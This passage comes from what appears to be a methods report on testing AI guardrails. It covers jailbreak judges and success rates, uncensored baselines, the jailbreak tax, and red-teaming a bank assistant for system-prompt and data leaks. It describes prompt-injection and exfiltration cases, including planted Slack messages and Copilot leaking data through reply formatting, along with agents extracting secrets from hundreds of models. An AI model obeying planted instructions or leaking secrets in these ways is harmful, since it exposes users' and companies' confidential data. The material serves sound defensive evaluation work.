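During the attacks, a quick first scorer decided which replies counted as successes, and the panel rejected many of them. In the PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8, the panel upheld only 15.5% of the replies the scorer had flagged, leaving 333 confirmed successes in 4,346 attempts, a rate of 7.7%. These figures imply that the first scorer flagged about 2,150 attempts, so the study would have reported a success rate of about 49% if it had used that scorer alone.

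Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% of all the replies the panel reviewed as harmful, while the other four judges rated between 58% and 67% as harmful. When Gemini did not rate a reply harmful, all four of the others had to do so for it to count, so the rule was stricter in practice than "four out of five" suggests. Franco points out that the same panel judged every target, which makes the comparison between models more reliable than the absolute rates.

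Comparisons of automated judges with human raters give mixed results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, and reports that people rated 5,205 of them harmless. It then tested four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier that Panfilov and colleagues had used, on a subset balanced between harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

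That result is alarming, but the test was unusually hard. It included only replies that one judge had already flagged as jailbreaks, and other judges may well make similar mistakes. In an ordinary experiment, most replies are flat refusals, which are easy to classify. People labelled only the flagged replies, so the study can't measure how many real jailbreaks the judges miss.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports its judge's error rates on 400 replies from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, including unflagged replies. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. It missed 33% of the jailbreaks in biology.

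Such errors make strong and weak targets look more alike, because they raise the measured jailbreak rate when jailbreaks are rare and lower it when they are common. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are real jailbreaks. A judge with these error rates finds about 15 of them and wrongly flags about 23 harmless replies, so the measured rate is 3.8%, almost double the true 2%. If 500 of the 1,000 are jailbreaks, the judge finds 382 and wrongly flags about 12 harmless replies, so the measured rate is 39% instead of 50%.

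Repeated tries give the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies, independently each time, a target that never gave a harmful reply would still appear to fail on 44% of requests after 25 tries. Real errors aren't independent, and a plain refusal rarely fools a judge, so the true effect is probably much smaller. But it could distort the capability curve. A better attacker may get the target to write more replies that are on topic but useless, and mistaking those for jailbreaks would exaggerate the advantage of capable attackers. Human labels for a sample of replies to weak and strong attackers would show whether this happened.

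Researchers can choose a judge based on which kind of error they would rather accept. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses Llama Guard, an open-weight model that had the fewest false alarms, even though GPT-4 agreed with expert labels most often, 88% of the time. This suits researchers who want to avoid overstating a new attack. For a company deciding whether its assistant is ready for customers, a missed jailbreak may well be the worse mistake, which would make the same judge a poor choice.

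### When the attacker fails

If all of an uncensored model's attacks on the bank's assistant fail, the model may be bad at attacking. Even if the model is a good attacker, its failure is only limited evidence that the assistant's guardrails work.

Another attacker of similar quality might succeed on different requests. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) tested TAP's search against four small open-weight models, guiding it either by a judge's scores or by a measure of how the target was likely to continue its text. The two versions found jailbreaks at similar rates, but partly for different requests. Together they produced usable jailbreaks for 78.4% of the cases on Llama-3.1-8B and 51.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, more than either did alone.

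A model with a low exam score can still be a harmful attacker. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes "investigator" models trained specifically to find inputs that produce a chosen behaviour. Some have only about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), yet they can jailbreak much larger models. Judging by the capability gap, we would expect such attackers to fail, but that measure was meant for general-purpose models following instructions and sets no upper limit on what a specialist model can do.

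More attempts also help the attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) used an internal helpful-only model to attack targets that were supposed to keep following their operator's instructions. The share of cases with at least one success rose with the number of times the attacker could query the target, whether it produced many independent attacks or could test and refine an attack before submitting it.

The attacker's success also depends on the information it has. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026), attacks worked best when the target diagnosed why an attempt had failed and a separate attacker wrote the next one. Without the target's reasoning, success fell by 6% to 17%. A developer testing its own model can usually see that reasoning, but an outside tester often can't, so an outsider's failed attack is weaker evidence that the model is secure.

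A weak defence can also stop attacks that weren't designed to get past it. Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received, and only five of DeepSeek-R1's 900 attack messages then led to a top-scoring reply. However, the attacker's instructions had been written for targets without the reminder, and someone who knew about it might find a way around it. The researchers also didn't measure how many innocent users the reminder would frustrate.

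The early Llama models appeared to resist persuasive messages well in the capability study, but one of them often answered when Chouldechova and colleagues repeated their requests, many of which weren't truly harmful. An experiment that tests a model's resistance to persuasion may not show how it responds to repeated requests, and vice versa.

A tester can at least check whether a failed attack came from a competent attacker. Before trying the bank's assistant, the red team could run the same attacker, with the same number of tries, against a model that others have already jailbroken. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the assistant is very little evidence that the assistant's guardrails work.

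## Comparing guarded models with uncensored ones

An attack success rate depends on the attacker's skill. A baseline comparison avoids this by giving the same plainly worded harmful requests to a guarded model and an uncensored copy. Testers treat the difference in compliance as the effect of the guardrails.

Take an invented example. A bank is considering an open-weight model for its assistant and sends 200 harmful requests to the guarded version and to an uncensored copy. The guarded model complies with 20 (10%) and the copy with 180 (90%). The guardrails seem to have stopped 160 of the 180 answers that the model would otherwise have given, or 89%. In general, if the guarded model complies at a rate *g* and the copy at a rate *u*, the share of answers stopped is

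1 − *g*/*u*.

This is only right if the copy behaves as the guarded model would without its guardrails. Suppose an expert checks the answers and finds that 15 of the guarded model's 20 and 90 of the copy's 180 are good enough to use. By this count, the guardrails stopped 75 useful answers, fewer than half the original figure of 160. But if removing the refusals damaged the model, and an undamaged version would have given 150 useful answers, the guardrails really stopped 135. Counting compliance overstated what the guardrails prevented, and using a damaged copy understated it. The bank can't tell from the compliance figures how large either error is.

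The bank must also decide which guardrails to measure. To measure refusal training alone, it should run the guarded version without filters or a system prompt, because the uncensored copy has neither.

### Uncensored models that still refuse

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 models from Hugging Face that had been modified to weaken their safeguards, and five unmodified ones. Each model got about 50 unsafe prompts on subjects such as election disinformation and crime. On average, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 18.8%.

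Individual modified models complied with 35% to 96% of requests. One unmodified model complied with 41%, more than the least compliant "uncensored" model. A tester who picks a baseline by its label could therefore end up with a model that refuses most requests, and would conclude that the guardrails on the other model have very little effect.

The two averages come mostly from different models, so the gap between them is a poor measure of the effect of guardrails. Three pairs in Sokhansanj's results are closer to the baseline design.

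| Model | Unmodified | Modified | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 4% | 67% | 63 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 12% | 82% | 70 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41% | 59% | 18 points |

A different modified version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 96% of the prompts. The same guardrails therefore appear to reduce compliance by either 70 or 84 percentage points, depending on which modified version the tester uses. With so few prompts, each percentage could also easily be off by ten points.

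Sokhansanj's scoring also affects the results. It counted vague, partial answers as compliance, and one modified model that complied with 90% of the prompts gave full answers to only 73%. The modified models produced more errors and gibberish, which counted as refusals, so a malfunctioning model can appear cautious.

Testers can't assume that removing refusals will work as well on a new model as on its predecessor. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares newer models with their predecessors after abliteration, which edits a model's internal numbers to stop it from refusing. With one class of methods, the newer Olmo model still refused 36.9 percentage points more often than the older one. With another class, the newer Gemma model refused 26.0 points less often than its predecessor. Six of the ten comparisons were compatible with no change. Testers therefore need to measure how often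 their own copy still refuses before they use it as a baseline.

### Side effects of removing refusals

An uncensored copy of a model may differ from the original in more than its refusals. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had two guarded models and their abliterated copies predict whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over the coming week. Each model made five predictions per share in each of 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600. The original models never refused the task, so copies that differed only in their refusals would have made much the same predictions.

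The uncensored Gemma predicted a rise more often than the original did, by 12.2 percentage points, and the uncensored Qwen did so by 7.4 points. Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly after uncensoring, while Qwen's rose. Qwen followed the formatting instructions equally well before and after, so a simple check of its abilities would have missed these changes.

This is limited evidence, because guessing share prices is very different from answering harmful requests and the same person made both uncensored copies. But the result undermines the assumption that an uncensored model differs from the original only in that it doesn't refuse. If a copy becomes more optimistic about shares, it may also become more willing to guess when it doesn't know the answer to a dangerous question, and counting refusals wouldn't reveal that change.

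Fafuła also found that the uncensored Gemma came with an outdated template, the file that arranges a prompt before the model processes it. The outdated template garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded the whole run and repeated it with the original template. Testers who don't check the template may be measuring a formatting error.

### Whether the answers are any good

Asking an uncensored model for dangerous instructions and getting a confident reply doesn't mean that the instructions work. StrongREJECT, a test that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built around 313 forbidden requests, therefore scores a model's willingness and the quality of its answer together. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score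 is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that doesn't refuse but gets only 2 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.38. A judge that only looked for refusals would have given it full marks.

Souly and colleagues compared several automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for stock refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by an average of 0.48, while StrongREJECT overestimated it by 0.01. StrongREJECT did much worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, though that study looked only at replies StrongREJECT had flagged. Still, the 0.01 figure is weak evidence that StrongREJECT will be accurate on new attacks and new models.

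Souly and colleagues used Dolphin, an uncensored model that answers forbidden requests without any jailbreak, to separate willingness to answer from ability. If a jailbreak lowers the quality of Dolphin's answers, the jailbreak has probably made the task harder. They applied 37 jailbreaks to all the requests and found that the ones that best overcame the refusals of guarded models tended to worsen Dolphin's answers the most.

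Sokhansanj's results suggest a possible flaw in this reasoning, because an uncensored model may still refuse sometimes. A second experiment by Souly and colleagues avoids this problem. They wrapped harmless exam questions, which should not trigger refusals, in the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o, a guarded model. Like the uncensored model, GPT-4o did worse with the more effective jailbreaks.

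### The jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) took models that answer school maths problems, trained or instructed them to refuse, and then jailbroke them. The original models provide a clean baseline, without the damage that removing refusals from a guarded model can cause, and every answer is either right or wrong.

They define the tax as the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

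tax = (*B* − *J*)/*B*.

Here *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it doesn't refuse. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make a jailbreak that often failed seem to make the model less capable.

The tax reached 92% in the worst case. Llama 3.1 70B normally gets 93.9% of these problems right, but under the automated PAIR attack it lost 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% of its answers right. Some of the loss may come from the attacker garbling problems as it rewrote them. Other jailbreaks caused almost no loss. A jailbreak's success rate gave no clear indication of its tax, so two attacks with the same success rate can differ greatly in how much useful help they extract.

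Larger Llama models lost no less accuracy than smaller ones when jailbroken. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that Anthropic's more capable Claude models lost less than its weaker ones. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of science questions, mostly on biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

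The two studies probably disagree because they used different jailbreaks. In 19 of the 28 that Zhu and colleagues used, the model had to decode a disguised request before it could answer. Weaker models often couldn't, which gave more capable models an advantage. Most of the jailbreaks also came from experienced red-teamers, and the researchers counted the best result from ten ways of asking each question, as a persistent attacker would. The strongest attack they tried reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

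Jailbreaks still reduce performance. This tax was nearly twice as high on the questions that needed the most reasoning as on those that needed the least (21.8% compared with 12.0%, averaged over the models). In a preliminary experiment with a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, some of the jailbreaks cut performance on an agent task by an average of 40%. But Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse, and that seems right. The argument that a jailbroken model will mostly produce nonsense is already much weaker for models like Opus 4.6 than it was in 2025, when there was decent evidence for it.

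### The terrorism pilot

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) tests guarded and uncensored models on the same questions. The London non-profit sent almost 2,500 questions about terrorist and extremist violence to 27 models, two of them uncensored. The test used no jailbreaks and allowed one answer per question.

The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. A judge that searched for refusal phrases could easily have counted those replies as refusals and reported a refusal rate of 72%.

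The two uncensored models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, about 92 each, excluding these two would raise the overall rate of full refusals to roughly 61% across the remaining 25. Measuring the effect of the two models' original guardrails would also require their scores before modification.

About a third of all responses gave what the organisation calls usable uplift, meaning help beyond what a person could easily find by searching the web. Counting compliance alone would have overstated the danger, because 43% of responses gave at least a partial answer, and roughly a quarter of these added little to a web search.

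In the pilot, the guarded models' compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose of a request changed from causing harm to research, although the technical content stayed the same. Compared with an uncensored model that answered everything, the guardrails would appear to stop 83% of answers when the stated purpose was harm and 58% when it was research. Any comparison with a baseline therefore depends on how the testers phrase their requests.

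It is debatable whether the rise is a failure. Real researchers ask about terrorism, and a model should not refuse them all. Tech Against Terrorism treats the difference as a weakness because anyone can claim to be a researcher. That argument is stronger for answers that would help someone build a weapon than for answers that would mainly help someone understand one, and the two averages don't distinguish between them.

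Refusal rates also varied widely by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third in several other weapons categories. The pilot covered 26 of the 151 types of misuse on the organisation's list, in English only. Tech Against Terrorism describes the results as a conservative floor. That is fair with respect to the number of attempts, because a real attacker can ask again. But the other 125 types may be better or worse guarded, so testing them could raise or lower the overall percentages.

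### Why the published figures don't form a ranking

DeepSeek-V3 looked nearly safe when asked plain questions, and so did a newer DeepSeek model. In May 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request, but three jailbreaks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every domain (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so it was about as useful to an attacker as an uncensored copy would have been.

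Ubicloud, a cloud company, gave the same model 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. It used two older attacks from a published test set, while FAR.AI chose attacks that it expected to work on this model. Both numbers may be right, since Ubicloud's measures how the model copes with familiar attacks and FAR.AI's measures how it copes with someone prepared to spend an hour or two attacking it.

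Scale AI, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, tested six models on cyber misuse in September. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the test, which used 1,849 single-message prompts written by people, with 20 tactics to get the model to cooperate. A judge model counted a reply as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

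The test had no uncensored baseline, but the closed models' low rates are very unlikely to reflect a lack of knowledge, since these models are among the most capable available. The other 56% of the open-weight model's responses are harder to interpret. The model may have refused those requests, or it may have tried to answer but written something too vague to count.

| Test | Models | What testers sent | What they counted | Result |
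|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 20 modified, 5 unmodified | About 50 plain prompts on many subjects | Full and partial answers | 74.1% and 18.8% |
| Tech Against Terrorism | 27, including 2 uncensored | Plain questions about terrorism | Compliance | 89% and 100% for the uncensored two |
| Struppek and colleagues | 1 guarded | Harmful requests with jailbreaks | Successful attacks | 98–100% |
| Oathout and colleagues | 6 | Cyber prompts with persuasive tactics | Replies specific enough to act on | 44% for the worst, under 1% for the best two |

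DeepSeek-V4-Pro complied with none of the plain questions, so its figure in the last column doesn't show that it is less restrained than the average uncensored model. The 44% for cyber misuse isn't directly comparable with the 74.1% for Sokhansanj's modified models, because Scale AI didn't count vague answers and Sokhansanj did. The tests also covered different subjects, and the terrorism pilot found large differences between subjects within a single test.

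Adjusting the numbers afterwards wouldn't fix this, because changing the test can reverse the ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on the same model. One led by 32 percentage points under the original settings, but trailed by 50 after the researchers changed how many answers each attack was allowed and how one attack searched for a successful message.

Testers can rank models only if they run the same test on each one. FAR.AI did this with four models in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks them by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably, and the costs differ more than a hundredfold. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000. A dollar cost is easier for a buyer to use than a percentage, but it will fall as soon as somebody publishes a cheaper attack.

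### What a model could do if its guardrails failed

Another reason to test a model that doesn't refuse is that developers want to know the worst a model could do before they release it, and refusals hide that. OpenAI had this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, its open-weight model. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the version it planned to release scored 0 because it refused to answer, so the score didn't show whether the model knew the answers.

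Outsiders can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so the 0 was very weak evidence about the risk of releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a nearly finished version to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its general abilities. They call this version "helpful-only", although they made it by training refusals out. It is a far better baseline than most of the modified models that Sokhansanj downloaded, because the developer had the original training system and could check for damage.

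OpenAI then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, imagining an attacker with expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two questions that this training was meant to answer. The first was whether such an attacker could bring the model up to what OpenAI calls High capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second was whether the release would give the public noticeably more biological capability than existing open-weight models already did.

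OpenAI answered no to both questions. In biology, the specially trained model beat OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the High level, on only one of the company's four tests, and by a single point. The researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 to estimate the most a jailbreaker could get out of it. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss.

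The cybersecurity results show why it helps to separate refusal from ability. The released model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't make it more dangerous. Without hints, every version failed every exercise in simulated networks. The limit here was the model's skill, so better guardrails would not have changed the score.

Wallace and colleagues used the same approach to check a different safeguard. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss, hoping it would learn less about dangerous subjects. To test this, the researchers compared it with o4-mini, which had learned from the full datasets. They trained the refusals out of both models, because refusals would have made the comparison impossible. The two models did about equally well in biology, so the reduction doesn't seem to have achieved much.

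One reason for caution about the reassuring conclusion is that OpenAI was testing its own product and used the results in deciding to release it. Another is that most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model, for instance by teaching it the material that OpenAI had left out. The researchers also didn't give the competing open-weight models the same special training. They point out that this makes gpt-oss look stronger by comparison, so any competitor that still beat it really was more capable.

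A more basic problem with comparing a new open-weight model to those already available is that each release can be only slightly more capable than the last, and a long enough series could still end with something very dangerous. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. Their findings also date from August 2025, and attackers can now download considerably better models.

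Outsiders can't train the refusals out of a closed model, but a jailbreak may get them much of the help it would give without them. The helpful-only version gives an upper limit on what they could gain, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that good jailbreaks now come close to it. Outside researchers can rarely check this, since developers keep their helpful-only versions to themselves. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access, so they can measure the jailbreak tax on harmful tasks instead of school maths.

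## Testing a company's own assistant for leaks

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were about dangerous knowledge that a model may have picked up in training. A company's own assistant can also leak confidential company information, and whether an answer is a leak can depend on who asks. For example, a manager may be entitled to know a team member's salary when a colleague isn't. Refusal training helps little here because the question itself is harmless. A leak test therefore has to vary the person asking as well as the question.

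### What an assistant can give away

Suppose the bank also has an internal assistant that searches company documents, looks up customer accounts and answers staff questions about policy. It could leak its system prompt. No control reliably keeps a prompt hidden, so the prompt should contain nothing damaging. OWASP gives the example of a banking chatbot whose prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker gains almost nothing by learning the limit if the payment software enforces it. But if only the prompt enforces it, an attacker may be able to get the model to ignore the limit, even if the figure is kept secret.

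Retrieved documents are a bigger worry. Before the model answers, the assistant searches the company's files and adds the matching passages to the model's context (the text it works from). If the search runs with the assistant's own broad permissions, an intern's question can retrieve board minutes that the intern isn't allowed to read. The search should therefore apply the permissions of the person asking before any text reaches the model. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that everyone in the conversation must have permission to see the material, which is a stricter rule when the assistant answers in a group chat.

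Another user's data can leak in a similar way, through account lookups or saved conversations. As with the assistant for customers, the bank's software should supply only the records the logged-in person is allowed to see, whatever that person claims in the chat.

Credentials, such as the key that lets the assistant use a mapping service, should stay in systems that the model can't read, but the software around the model can still leak them. Nastaj (2025), in *From the AI Red Teaming Diary*, describes an authorised test for a logistics company in which unusual input made the chatbot's software, rather than the model, return a detailed error message. The message contained the whole settings record for one of the chatbot's clients, and another client's record included a key to a Copilot service. Nastaj advises keeping secrets out of such records and making error messages short and generic.

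The last kind of leak is memorised training data. If the bank trains its model further on internal documents, the model may later repeat passages from them to anyone. A permission check when someone asks a question can't remove a document from what the model has learned, so the bank should train a shared model only on material that all its users are allowed to see.

Most of these controls are outside the model. Aalto University's teaching text *Attacking LLM Systems* describes leakage as often a problem of system design and lists careless logging as one cause. An assistant could answer every question properly while its logs expose the same customer records to staff who shouldn't see them.

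### OWASP's advice on hidden context

The System Prompt Leakage entry in OWASP's 2025 list of risks became Hidden Context Exposure in the 2026 list. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new entry covers all the hidden text an application gives its model, not only the system prompt.

OWASP advises designers to assume that outsiders can discover all of this. A company can still keep its prompts private, but it should lose little if someone else publishes them. A leak's severity ranges from informational, when the text contains nothing sensitive, to critical, when the text contains working credentials or when the application relies on its secrecy to control what each user may do.

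Many cases fall in between. SecureFlag gives the example of an attacker who learns the names and parameters of an assistant's tools. No secret has leaked yet, but the attacker knows what to target. In a test for a bank, Nastaj got round an assistant's restrictions through the field for the assistant's name. A leaked system prompt then showed that this had worked because the application copied the name, which any user could choose, into its own trusted instructions.

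For the new list, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' judgement against real incidents for the first time. According to Invicti, it collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. The experts' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. Disclosure of sensitive information ranked second in the vote, in the incident data and in the final list.

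The experts ranked prompt injection first, but the incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if companies failed to notice attacks or didn't disclose them. A leak from one department to another inside a bank would probably never appear in a public database, so the ranking is little help in estimating how common such leaks are.

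### How often prompts leak, and how researchers can tell

In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026), Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested 200 live applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. They sent each attack query ten times. Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 leaked their system prompts, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms.

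Most of these leaks would mainly help a competitor copy the application. Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, but only 4.7% revealed the contents of its document collection and 1.6% contained access secrets such as service keys. That 1.6% still amounts to about 17 applications, including a popular travel planner. The researchers reported the leaks to all six platforms, and Alibaba and Baidu classed them as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

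About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions in their prompts not to reveal them. Such instructions can therefore fail, but the figure doesn't show whether they help, because Yang and colleagues don't report what share of the applications that didn't leak had them. Their separate comparison of seven defences is better evidence. Protective wording in the prompt kept applications useful but gave limited protection. Filtering the output or replacing the written prompt with learned numbers protected better but made applications less useful.

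Yang and colleagues couldn't see the real prompts, which raises the problem of false leaks. A language model asked for its hidden instructions may make up plausible ones, and it can invent a password just as easily. A tester who accepts the made-up text as real will report a leak that never happened, and the company may spend days looking for the source.

Where they could, the researchers asked the application's developer to confirm the leak. Otherwise, they required consistent content in at least seven of the ten replies and agreement between two reviewers. This second check should catch random inventions, but it may miss a good guess that the model makes every time, and a travel planner's instructions are fairly easy to guess.

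*Just Ask* (2026), which also relied on consistency, reports that an AI agent extracted the system prompts of all 41 commercial models it tried. For one product, the researchers compared the extracted prompt with text that others had recovered from its software package. The wording differed, but the operating rules were the same. This check is convincing for that product, but it doesn't show how accurate the other extractions were.

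Planting a secret in the system prompt avoids the problem. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave each model they tested a system prompt containing a random string of 16 letters and digits and an instruction never to reveal it. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ such strings, so a model that outputs the right one has not guessed it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to extract the string from 363 models on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies.

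The agent succeeded with 296 of the models, or 82%. Another 17 turned out to be untestable, for example because they produced only audio, so the agent succeeded with 86% of the testable models. The software hid the string from the agent even after a success, because the agent might otherwise have included it in another conversation, where the target could have repeated it and produced a false leak of a different kind.

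These high rates support OWASP's advice, but the bank can't use them to estimate how likely its assistant is to leak a customer's balance. Serpa and colleagues tested models without the filters and permission checks of a finished product, and Yang and colleagues tested public applications, many of which were little more than a prompt. Neither study measured leaks between employees with different permissions.

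### Leaks that pass the permission check

A flaw in Slack AI, which answers questions using a company's Slack messages, shows why permission checks, though necessary, are not enough. As Serpa and colleagues recount, the security company PromptArmor showed in 2024 that a message planted in a public channel could make the assistant leak data from a victim's private channels through a link. Checking the victim's permissions would not have stopped the assistant from retrieving the data, because the victim was allowed to read those channels. The assistant failed afterwards, when it followed an outsider's instruction about what to do with the data.

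The other flaw was in Microsoft's Copilot. According to Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10*, an indirect prompt injection made Copilot leak secrets through the formatting of its reply. Some programs automatically load outside content that a reply mentions, and the request for that content can carry data with it. Wiz calls the attack the first confirmed one of its type on a live product to need no action by the user. Microsoft patched the flaw in May 2025.

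To stop this kind of leak, a company has to restrict where the assistant can send data, such as by blocking links to and images from unapproved addresses. Its testers also have to plant instructions in documents and messages, because these attacks succeed more often than ones typed into the chat window. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a 2025 contest in which attempts to breach confidentiality succeeded in 7.8% of sessions when players attacked directly and in 29.8% when they attacked through outside data.

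### The steps of an authorised test

The test starts with a written scope that lists the systems, accounts and methods the testers may use. The bank's scope should also require testers to stop and report any real customer data they come across, and list whom to call if something breaks, which may well happen. In one of Nastaj's tests, sending a demanding request 100 times took the application down for about ten minutes.

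The other reason to test a copy is that it can contain invented customers and documents, so a successful attack exposes no real data. Everything else should match the live assistant, including the model version, system prompt, filters and permission software. If the permission checks are switched off for convenience, the test can't show whether they work.

The testers then set up accounts with different permissions and plant a different secret in each place that could leak. They can tell from a leaked secret which control to repair.

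| Where the testers plant the secret | Account that tries to get it | Likely fault if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Any employee | Prompt is discoverable, as expected; serious only if real prompts contain secrets |
| Document for managers | Employee who isn't a manager | Search ignores the user's permissions |
| Invented customer's record | Employee with no access to that customer | Account lookup doesn't check who is asking |
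| Fake key for a connected tool | Any employee | Credentials reach the model or its error messages |
| Document in the training data | Employee without access to the original | Model memorised restricted text |

Testers should also request the manager's document from the manager's account. If that request fails, the search may be broken, and the other employee's failure to find the document is no evidence that the permissions work.

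Random strings are easy to recognise, but a model may treat them differently from real data. Serpa and colleagues point out that a model might reveal a meaningless code but still withhold a credit card number. The bank should therefore use some secrets that look like its own data, such as a fake customer with a unique address, and make sure they don't belong to a real person.

Next, the testers try many approaches, including ordinary questions, direct requests, false claims of authority, changes of language or format, long conversations and instructions planted in documents. Language is easy to overlook. Serpa and colleagues recorded 300 successes, including four on models released later, and 170 of the 300 involved a language other than English. Most of these were in French, largely because the agent tried French first and moved on once a model failed.

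Tests should score ordinary questions separately from deliberate attempts to extract data. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) measured leaks from agents that retrieve stored data, using models from five providers. When the researchers removed the explicit attempts at extraction from their prompts, leakage fell sharply for all five. If a bank combined both kinds of prompt in one score, it couldn't tell how often staff would see restricted data by accident or how well the assistant resists an attack.

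The testers should also repeat each attempt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that models sometimes failed when the same prompt was repeated with the same settings, and failed more often at settings that made their output more random. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, recommends choosing the number of attempts in advance, since testers could otherwise stop wherever the result looks best. It also recommends reporting how varied the attempts were and what the testers did after an early success.

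Testers score the assistant by searching for the planted secrets in everything that leaves the system, including error messages, links and logs. They should count partial leaks separately. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, one model that was given more retrieved records leaked something every time but leaked everything in only 5.6% of cases. If a request fails for technical reasons, testers shouldn't count it as a successful defence.

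The bank should fix the control that failed. If an ordinary employee got the manager's document, the bank should correct the permissions in its search, because adding another sentence to the system prompt would leave the document accessible. The testers then repeat the successful attacks. They also try variations, because a changed defence may still fail against near-copies of the attack that broke it, as in Tensor Trust. Finally, they repeat the permitted requests to check whether the repair has stopped the assistant from doing its job.

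### Rehearsing with a weak stand-in

Before testing the copy, the bank's team can replace its model with a deliberately vulnerable or uncensored one. The first benefit is that the team can catch faults in the test before reporting a clean result to the board. If a model that leaks secrets easily produces no recorded leaks, the scoring program is probably searching in the wrong place, or the planted secrets never reached the model.

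A weak stand-in also shows which controls don't depend on the model. Suppose it tries to follow every instruction but still can't reveal another customer's balance, because the software never supplies the record. This is good evidence that the permission check works without the model's help, provided the stand-in can use the lookup tool properly. A model that can't use the tool would fail to get the record even if the check were broken.

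Results about the model's own behaviour don't carry over from one model to another. Serpa and colleagues' agent got the secret out of GPT-5.1 but not GPT-5, and out of Grok 4.5 but not Grok 4.6. It also succeeded with a fast version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro but not the standard one. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers didn't repeat every attack on every model. But if closely related models can give different results, an uncensored model from another company is a very poor guide to how the bank's model will behave.

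The stand-in can overstate or understate the production model's weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen and on none of the closed models in their contest. A team that rehearsed on Qwen might waste time repairing weaknesses the production model doesn't have. The 95 are a selection, so they don't show how often attacks fail to carry over. Many do carry over, as the replayed attacks from LLMail-Inject showed. A team can only find out which ones work on the real system by running them on the copy of it.

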